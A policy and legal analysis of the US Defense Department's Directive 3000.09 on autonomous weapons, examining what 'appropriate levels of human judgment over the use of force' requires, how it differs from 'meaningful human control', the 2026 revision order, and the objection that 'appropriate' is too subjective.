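# "Appropriate Human Judgment" over the Use of Force as a Legal Standard for Autonomous Weapons

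## Autonomous weapons and the American rule on human judgment

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. The main American rule on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define that phrase. Until recently few people outside the Pentagon and the arms-control world paid attention to the wording, but in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the department to update the directive, and bills from the same year would write the phrase into statute.

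### The classes of weapon

American policy classifies weapons by what the operator does, not by how sophisticated the machine is. The distinction depends on the verbs "select" and "engage". The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's current public text, defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. It has no entry for "engage", but it defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, so to engage a target is to use force on it. If a soldier chooses a tank and a missile homes in on it, the soldier has selected the target and the missile engages it.

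That missile is a semi-autonomous weapon, one meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. A real example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area, then dives on its target and explodes). According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, operators piloted earlier versions until the final dive, when the munition could keep chasing the chosen target even after the data link failed. A semi-autonomous weapon may also track possible targets on its own, point them out to the operator, rank the ones already selected and time the shot.

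The operator may also select a group of targets instead of a single one. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose or have begun to select targets themselves. The answer matters because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the Pentagon's most demanding review.

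An operator-supervised system can select and engage targets without help, but its operator can watch and override it. Under the glossary entry, the operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones in these terms, with an "operator on the loop" who supervises while the drone runs the whole mission. Just Security reports, from a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, that in practice the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which makes a drone used this way semi-autonomous. The same aircraft can therefore fall into either class, depending on how a military uses it.

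No one monitors an unsupervised system or can stop it after activation. The directive has no separate name for this class, but its definition of an autonomous weapon covers any system that selects and engages targets on its own, whether or not an operator supervises it. The nearest current example is the Russian V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025. It can operate where jamming has cut the radio link, and it reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved, though it is uncertain how autonomous it is. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but they later describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon's definition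 arguably also covers an older weapon, Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s.

Military writers often describe the same classes by the operator's place in a decision "loop": in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for supervised ones, and out of the loop for the rest. This shorthand obscures that a weapon can move between classes in the field. Some analysts think the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked retreating fighters in Libya with no data link to an operator. Its maker, which intends a human operator to perform such strikes, disputes that the drone acted autonomously. The directive addresses this problem through rules based on a weapon's intended use. Officials must review a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. If a weapon has not had the senior review, commanders need specific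 approval before using it in a way that would have required one.

### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version of the directive on 21 November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the second, which took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the update, had said the year before that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound (Breaking Defense, 2023). The update lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added the department's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for identifying which weapons need senior review, and a working group to support the reviewers. In a second article, Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

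In both versions, the central sentence requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The only change to that sentence was from "shall be designed" to "will be designed". Several other differences from the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) matter more.

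| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other operational constraints |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | Local defence of crewed bases and platforms, with humans excluded as targets | The same kind of defence, against equipment only, and also the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
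| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Must not go on to select and engage new targets alone | No equivalent sentence |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Could not cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review |

The loss of the sentence on communications probably has only a modest effect. A drone built to start choosing targets when its link drops has an autonomous mode, so under the 2023 text it needs senior approval unless it fits one of the narrow exemptions. The change to the waiver is also smaller than it seems, because a different paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, makes the armed services responsible for a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify.

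### What the directive demands

The first requirement, set out in the rule's central sentence, is that a weapon be designed to let its commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Officials read this as covering the decision to use the weapon more than hands-on control of it. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

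The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from an operator before continuing. The directive sets no number of hours or square kilometres, so the limit depends on the commander's plan, which could be to search one valley for twenty minutes or a whole province for a week. A weapon with no radio link cannot obtain operator input, but it can still comply by terminating the engagement on its own.

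Testing must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and test again when the software changes. The directive counts many things as failure, including operator error, jamming, decoys and coding mistakes. Under its glossary, minimizing failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything.

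The directive also requires that trained operators can readily understand the controls, which must show the system's status and come with clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Weapons that use AI must also follow the department's ethical principles, including "Governable", which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A weapon that no one can control after launch seems unable to meet that principle unless a built-in cut-off is enough, and the directive leaves open whether it is.

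Senior officials then review the weapon twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps to the limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. Before fielding, the weapon needs approval again, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. By then, the weapon's capabilities and controls, along with the doctrine and training for its use, must "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment, and tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct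 unintended behaviour.

The timing of the review leaves some activity outside it. Engineers can do early research without senior approval, because formal development begins only after the preliminary design review or, for major programmes, at a later acquisition milestone. Fielding means operational use, so tests, exercises and experiments do not count. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

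Four classes of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that strike only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again striking only equipment;
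- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The exemption covers only the senior review, so these weapons must still meet the central requirement and pass the ordinary tests. No unsupervised weapon that uses lethal force is on the list, so every such weapon needs the three signatures twice, unless an earlier approval covers it or the department grants a waiver.

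The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unexploded ordnance or mines. The exclusion of mines is curious, because nobody chooses the victim at the moment a mine goes off. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

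Finally, in cases of "urgent military need," any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review and the checks that belong to it. The waiver does not affect the central sentence, which is in another paragraph. A weapon fielded under a waiver must therefore still allow appropriate human judgment, but no senior official has to verify that it does.

### Permission and its limits

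American policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, corrects "a number of news reports" that said it did. An unsupervised weapon that attacks people could go into service under the directive if it met the requirements and the reviewers approved it.

Pentagon statements have made the rule less clear. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator after activation, and it sets out how to get such a weapon approved. The official may have been describing practice, which outsiders cannot check.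 Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon of this kind, and no denial from the department. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

The directive is also only executive policy, so one Deputy Secretary could sign it and another could replace it without a vote in Congress. Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to keep it informed, through three successive annual defence acts listed by the Congressional Research Service. The Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The Secretary must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and tell Congress about waivers. These duties do not let Congress block a change.

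### Memorandum 11 and the state of the revision

The order to rewrite the directive came during a dispute over who sets the limits on military AI. Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract terms that removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Today article *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm.

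On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that, the directive's first fixed revision cycle. (The memorandum uses the title Secretary of War, following the department's secondary name since September 2025.)

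The new text must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which has two competing aims. Agencies must speed up the adoption of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An unsupervised weapon would be difficult to reconcile with a strict reading of that definition, though the words "as needed" leave room for a looser one. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. The closest wording is "appropriate human oversight", which appears in an accusation that America's competitors neglect it. Trump's order therefore did not require the Pentagon to keep or remove the central sentence.

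A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) credited the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow for termination and resist enemy manipulation. He asked what the department would do to reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, cut back testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. Much of his concern was strategic. If an autonomous weapon killed allied soldiers or civilians in a host country, that country might withdraw American basing or overflight rights, and an adversary could try to bring this about by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. The letter included six questions, on subjects such as friendly fire, host-nation civilians and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons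 in their territory, and Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. He had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology. Others saw the rewrite as a chance to improve the definitions. An article in Just Security called for the Pentagon to specify how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group". Bondar and Mande at CSIS went further, arguing that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many drones at once, because in their view the decision to strike is moving from the drone to that software.

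No revised directive could be found publicly as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, and the legally required notice goes to congressional committees, which need not publish it. The 2023 version is the latest public one, so it is unknown whether the directive still contains the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment."

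The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to organise the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. On 2 December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation that the project's leaders are seeking, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to their memo.

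## What the phrase requires, and how it differs from control

Directive 3000.09 does not define its central phrase, so the best guide to its meaning is how American officials have explained it to other governments. They have done so mostly in Geneva, where members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase has been central to the American position at those talks. According to Just Security, the American delegation said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for that year's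 August session, gives a much fuller account.

### The phrase, word by word

The word "appropriate" makes the required level of judgment depend on the circumstances. In the 2018 paper, the United States denied that there is "a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The level can vary with the weapon, the domain and type of warfare, and the operational situation. It can also vary between functions of the same weapon, since a computer may perform some of them better than a person. Just Security adds the time available to engage and the ways the weapon might fail.

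The appropriate level of human judgment varies with several factors, but listing them does not explain what that judgment must achieve. The American delegation never defined this, but it came close when it described the "key issue" as ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On that view, people have exercised enough judgment when the resulting force is what they intended. The directive's separate duty of care covers whether their intentions were lawful and sensible.

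Less human involvement can therefore sometimes be more appropriate, a conclusion the American paper endorses. Its examples are the Phalanx gun that protects ships, the Aegis naval combat system and the Patriot air-defence battery, all defensive systems that can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The delegation expected such situations to become more common as the technology improves. The amount of hands-on involvement the phrase requires could therefore fall over the years even if its wording stays the same.

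"Levels" could refer to an amount of judgment or to different kinds of it, such as a general's judgment about a campaign and a gunner's about a truck. The directive's text slightly favours the first reading. Under one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and care more naturally varies in degree than in kind. But the American paper's discussion of dividing functions between people and computers fits the second reading just as well.

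If "levels" of human judgment are amounts, measuring them requires a scale. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted one from research on human-machine interaction. At the highest of its five levels, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, software lists targets and a person chooses among them; at the third, software picks the target and a person must approve it; at the fourth, software picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto it. At the lowest, software selects and attacks targets with no human involvement. This scale measures control over individual attacks well, but judgment poorly. A commander who studies a valley for a week before releasing a drone to find and attack targets there ranks at the lowest level, as does one who releases the same drone after a glance at the map.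 The directive provides no scale that would distinguish them.

"Judgment" is a mental act, and a person can have full control of a weapon without exercising it. The American paper describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends, and who therefore exercises "little, if any, judgment".

Soldiers describe the missing act more clearly than the policy does. Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes it as inferring intent, considering context, assessing behaviour and weighing social cues. A child crouched beside a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to work out which. Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, gives an example of failure from his own service. Twenty hours into a firefight in August 2009, radio intercepts indicated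 that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and then his machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos had good information, thought about it and took responsibility, which is all the phrase could require of a platoon leader, and the decision was still wrong. A duty to exercise judgment governs how people reach a decision, so it cannot guarantee the result. Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep the lethal decision in close ground combat because, he argues, AI "computes; it does not judge". He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in emptier settings such as the open ocean, and that software that flagged contradictions in his sensor feeds might have changed the outcome that day.

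The directive requires weapons to be designed to "allow" commanders and operators to exercise judgment. This is a requirement on engineers, so an operator who fails to exercise judgment does not make a well-designed weapon non-compliant. Other paragraphs cover the people involved. Besides the duty of care, they require the armed services to certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. Neither the central sentence nor those paragraphs specify how to divide that judgment between the commander and the operator.

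The most ambiguous part of the phrase is "over the use of force", which could refer to the decision to launch an attack or to every shot within it. The directive's glossary offers some support for the second reading, because its entry for an unintended engagement also contains the words "the use of force", and there they clearly cover a single strike.

The directive includes a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which strongly suggests that it does not require a person to judge each shot. If it did, no weapon in that class could pass, and the procedure would have no purpose. American officials have confirmed this broader reading. The 2018 paper calls the requirement a "deliberate decision to permit" weapons that people have programmed to make targeting "decisions". In a later submission, the United States (2020) listed, as one use of autonomous functions, engaging specific targets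 that the commander "did not know of" when activating the weapon.

In its summary for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service says the phrase requires people to decide "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, and to determine that the use will be careful and lawful. It does not require manual control of the weapon, although this "is often reported". The list does not include the choice of a specific target, so a commander need not know which particular truck the weapon will attack. The commander must still know what kind of target it will attack, because otherwise they could not decide why to use it.

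### Why the United States rejects "control"

Most countries at the Geneva talks prefer the term "human control," and the American delegation devoted about a quarter of its 2018 paper to arguing against it. The delegation first objected that people interpret "control" so differently that the word hinders discussion. This is true, but the objection is awkward for the United States because its own officials had described its preferred phrase, "appropriate human judgment," as deliberately vague. An article in Just Security describes the two terms as equally ambiguous.

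The delegation also argued that a weapon's controls are so specific to it that lessons from one weapon rarely apply to another. It said the purpose of existing treaties is to protect civilians and keep attacks directed at military targets, and that human control may help with this but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". In the delegation's view, people can be accountable without manual control, because a machine is not a moral agent that comes between a commander and the consequences of a decision to use force.

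Another argument is that taking control away from a person can better serve that person's intentions. The American paper's example is a US Air Force system that takes the controls of an aircraft about to fly into the ground and returns them to the pilot once the danger has passed. The example shows that control can be separated from intention, but it is weaker evidence that control can be separated from judgment, because the pilot may be exercising neither control nor judgment in that moment. The system works without the pilot's judgment only because every pilot wants to avoid crashing. Targeting is harder because the soldier may not yet know whether the figure in the window is an enemy.

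The paper also makes a better point, that automation can support judgment more directly by taking over basic tasks so that the operator has time to understand the wider situation.

The US delegation sometimes used the word "control" to support its own position. It argued that "smart" weapons have increased the degree of control that states exercise over the use of force, and cited the HARM missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which senses the kind of target its makers programmed it to find. So the United States mainly objects to requiring control over the weapon, in the sense of operating it manually. It says it already has control over force, meaning that people set the terms on which violence happens, and that it wants more. Supporters of "meaningful human control" say they want that too, but the two sides disagree about how closely the terms must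 fit each attack.

### Meaningful human control

The rival standard comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons and takes its name from a treaty provision on legal reviews of new arms. It introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and insisted that people exercise such control over individual attacks. In a paper that November it gave three elements:

- **Information.** The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate knowledge of the target area, of why the system has suggested a particular object as a target, of the mission's aims, and of the effects the weapon will have there.
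- **Action.** A human operator must take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 in 2016, expanded the group's 2013 list of three elements. He wrote that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that users should have accurate information about the outcome they seek, the technology and the context. He also called for timely human judgment and action, a potential for timely intervention, and a framework of accountability. Article 36 thus treats judgment as one of several elements of control. The important addition is intervention, which the 2013 list did not mention.

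According to Human Rights Watch (2018), states added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to the word "control" to stress that it "should not be illusory". In that use, "appropriate" was meant to make the demand firmer, but American officials attach it to "judgment" to keep the demand flexible.

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 directive, and Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the 2023 update, offered a different account in a 2015 primer for CNAS. They also named three components: people make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use. Horowitz and Scharre based their account partly on how militaries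 already use weapons, and they warned against a definition so strict that familiar arms would fail it. For example, a definition that required the ability to recall a weapon after launch would exclude the bow and arrow, even though the archer makes the decision to shoot.

The two accounts agree on a good deal, including a human decision based on real information and a weapon that behaves as its users expect. They differ on what happens after release. Moyes's list includes at least the potential for a person to stop the weapon, which none of Horowitz and Scharre's components requires. Horowitz and Scharre's account is also very close to the official reading of "appropriate levels of human judgment", perhaps because Scharre led the working group that drafted the Pentagon directive containing the phrase. Someone who accepts their account can regard the American phrase and meaningful human control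 as nearly the same requirement.

Campaigners do not accept the American reading. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, sought human control of "weapons systems and individual attacks in all circumstances". In another paper from that spring, the coalition tied control to the "critical functions" of identifying a target, selecting it and applying force (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). The American reading allows a machine to perform all three after launch.

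Governments have since made the terminology even less clear. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's military AI policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", its wider doctrine to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The draft text at the Geneva talks now combines the two rival nouns in the phrase "human judgment and control". The label a government chooses is therefore weak evidence of what it would forbid. Asking when the human contribution must take place is more useful.

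### The wider loop

Two Dutch government advisory bodies concluded in a joint 2015 report that people can exercise meaningful control over a weapon through decisions made before launch, even if nobody can stop it afterward. Talk of people in or on the loop usually concerns the few seconds in which a weapon finds a target and fires. The Dutch report considered a "wider loop" around those seconds, in which people choose an objective, decide what characteristics a target must have, select a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and decide whether to go ahead.

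The directive similarly requires senior officials to verify, before formal development, that a weapon's design allows appropriate human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes". Under this wording, judgment exercised during planning counts as judgment over force. The corresponding check before fielding omits those words, but nothing suggests that the department meant to apply a narrower standard at that stage.

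The American paper of 2018 shows how people can exercise judgment during planning. Engineers might program a weapon to operate only inside set boundaries. If those boundaries enclose only an enemy headquarters complex, the commander has already judged everything within them to be a lawful target, much as an artillery officer does before shelling the same ground. Or the weapon might react only to a signature that civilian objects do not give off, such as the emissions of a military radar. In both examples the machine does not need to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, because a person dealt with that problem in advance by choosing the place or the signal.

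The method depends on the facts staying as the planner expected, and in war they often change. The American delegation acknowledged this when it wrote that even an attack on an authorized target could count as unintended if the situation changed significantly between authorization and engagement, for example because a cease-fire had been agreed. Just Security's example of a scattered tank formation raises the same difficulty. A swarm that hunted the tanks one at a time would "arguably break the chain of human judgment" that began with the choice of the formation as a target.

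Judgment in the wider loop is therefore a forecast, and it becomes less reliable with time and distance. A commander can predict who will be in an empty valley over the next twenty minutes far better than who will be on a province's roads next week. The directive's limits on time and area matter so much to the official reading because they keep the weapon within the period and place for which someone has considered the consequences.

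Critics can fairly reply that the wider loop can be defined too loosely. Every launch follows some planning, so if any planning is enough, every weapon meets the standard. The wider loop is a serious standard only when it specifies what the planners must have settled: the kind of target, the place, the period, the civilians likely to be present, and how the weapon behaves when it meets something unexpected. The Dutch advisers specified much of this, while the American phrase leaves it to the reviewers and the commander.

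### Three cases

Judgment is distinct from oversight, intervention and approval. Oversight means watching a weapon with enough information to notice that something is wrong. Intervention means stopping or redirecting the weapon after activation. Approval means that a person permits each attack before it happens. A weapon can allow any one of these without the others.

| | Operator approves every target without looking | Commander studies an area, then releases a weapon nobody can recall | Supervisor has a stop button and no useful information |
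|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment over the use of force | Little or none by the operator | Yes, on the official reading | None by the supervisor |
| Oversight | No | No | No |
| Ability to intervene | Yes, by withholding approval | No | Yes |
| Approval of each attack | Yes, in form | No | No |
| Meaningful human control (Article 36) | No | Doubtful on the 2013 elements, no on the 2016 ones | No |
| Meaningful human control (Horowitz and Scharre) | No | Yes, if the commander knows enough and the weapon is well tested | No |

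In the first case, the operator is literally in the loop. Software proposes a target, and the weapon fires only after the operator clicks. Ingvild Bode (2026), a political scientist who studies military AI, calls this "nominal human control". The American delegation used almost the same case to show that control does not guarantee judgment, and even described the button-presser as having "meaningful control". Article 36 would disagree, since its information element is meant to exclude this operator. Writing for the group in 2016, Heather Roff and Moyes said that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue without real awareness falls short of exercising human control. The case is strong evidence against a rule that requires only a human click, but it does not favour judgment over meaningful human control, since the operator fails both standards.

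Whether the weapon in this case breaks the directive depends on why the operator is not looking. If the screen shows everything necessary and the operator is bored, as people who supervise reliable automation tend to become, the design may comply and the fault lies with the operator's care or training. If the system sends a new target every two seconds, nobody could judge them, so the design does not "allow" judgment. If a commander confined the whole operation to an enemy airfield after careful study, the operation does contain real human judgment, though the operator's clicks add nothing to it.

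In the second case, the commander reads the reconnaissance reports, checks for villages, limits the weapon to enemy armour in one valley for half an hour, and launches it. After that, nobody monitors the weapon or can intervene. On the official reading, this commander has exercised judgment over the use of force by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. The launch could also meet Horowitz and Scharre's components. On Article 36's terms, the answer depends first on whether the launch starts one attack or each strike on a tank is a separate attack that needs its own human step. The 2016 list then counts against the weapon because nobody can intervene.

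This is the only one of the three cases in which the two standards lead to different conclusions, so it matters most for American policy. The commander did the thinking that the button-presser skipped, but has less power over the weapon. Someone who cares mainly about considered decisions will prefer the commander, while someone who worries about a bus of refugees entering the valley in the twentieth minute will want a person who can call the weapon off. Study beforehand can't replace that person. A built-in cut-off helps if the weapon overruns its half hour, but it doesn't protect a bus that arrives before then.

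The supervisor in the third case can intervene but has no oversight. The console has a light that shows the weapon is working and a button that ends the mission, but it doesn't show what the weapon is about to hit. Any decision to press the button is therefore a guess, and the supervisor adds no judgment beyond what the person who launched the weapon may have exercised.

Under the directive, a weapon's controls are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". This console's status light cannot do that, though the console might pass on a generous reading of the rules in the same paragraph, since the light reports the system's status and the button switches it off. The weapon would also have trouble qualifying as operator-supervised, because an operator who cannot see unacceptable damage coming would stop the weapon in time only by luck.

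## The objection that "appropriate" is hopelessly subjective

A console with one light and one button could pass or fail the directive depending on how strictly a reviewer reads it, and "appropriate" is the word that leaves the reviewer the most discretion. Critics say this discretion is unlimited. They argue that the rule forbids nothing, because no text defines the appropriate level of human judgment and officials can therefore call any level appropriate.

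### Who makes the objection

The objection spread beyond specialists in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, states it most clearly. The post complains that the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, that the US government itself calls it "a flexible term", and that the institution deciding what is appropriate also wants to use the weapon.

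The post was a response to the deal OpenAI signed after Anthropic refused. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The technology news site The Decoder objected that the directive requires no human approval before force, only an "appropriate" level of judgment. The gap between the clause and the directive may be even wider, since American diplomats spent years arguing against a requirement of "control". If no department policy requires human control over such weapons, the clause restricts very little. OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards, chiefly that its models run in the cloud and not on the weapon. According to the guest post, a model in the cloud can still steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does.

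Other companies' terms also use the word "appropriate". Google's classified contract reportedly contains language against using its AI in autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human supervision and control", according to Fudan University, which cites a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information. Even Anthropic reportedly asked only for assurances about weapons without "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the request. Sarah Shoker, who writes on AI and the military, concluded in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that Anthropic was asking for what American policy already provides. The Decoder read the same sentence of the policy and thought it fell short of the request.

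The bills in Congress drew similar complaints. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two other advocacy groups told the armed services committees that the phrase "is undefined" and that the Pentagon could rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. NOTUS noted that the Senate's defence bill repeats the phrase without details of what the judgment would look like. Yet three House members said in July that their own bill would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a "clear legal requirement" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026)).

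The Pentagon can rewrite the directive, so critics can reasonably worry about how long the rule will last. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo in January had "apparently removed" the requirement, although Trump's order in June to update the directive suggests that it was still in force. A statute would largely solve this problem, but it can be as unclear as a directive, so the objection to the word "appropriate" needs a separate answer.

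### The argument and its three charges

Put as a series of premises, the objection runs:

1. A requirement constrains the Pentagon only if it rules out some weapon, or some use of a weapon, that the Pentagon might otherwise want.
2. The directive requires an "appropriate" level of human judgment, and neither its text nor any official statement fixes where that level begins.
3. What counts as appropriate depends on how much weight a person gives to speed, military advantage and the lives at risk. People with different values will give different answers, and nobody can show that one of them is wrong.
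4. The Pentagon decides which answer applies to its own weapons.
5. The Pentagon can therefore find any level of judgment appropriate, and the requirement rules out nothing.

The argument combines the charges that "appropriate" is vague (premise 2), evaluative (premise 3), and self-judging (premise 4). A requirement is self-judging if the party bound by it also decides whether it has been met. A requirement can have one of these faults without the others. "Tall" is vague but involves no moral values, and a speed limit that drivers enforce on themselves is precise but self-judging.

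### Vagueness

Most laws are unclear in some cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. The rule still has meaning despite this uncertainty, because people can apply it to ordinary cars without difficulty.

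"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has clear cases too. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, identified some for the rival phrase. A trained, informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does clearly exercises meaningful control, while an untrained person acting as a "human rubber stamp" clearly does not. The same cases work for judgment, since a system that sends targets faster than anyone can consider them, with no earlier human choice limiting what it may attack, fails the standard on any reading. The phrase therefore rules something out, so the argument's conclusion is too strong.

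The harder problem is that many cases fall between the clear ones. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, takes the standard to mean that commanders and operators must be able to "understand, intervene in, and override" a system. An article in War on the Rocks maintains that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Unsupervised weapons, the main subject of the debate, fail on the first reading but could pass on the second. The directive's approval procedure favours the second reading but leaves open which unsupervised weapons should pass, and over how large an area and for how long they may operate.

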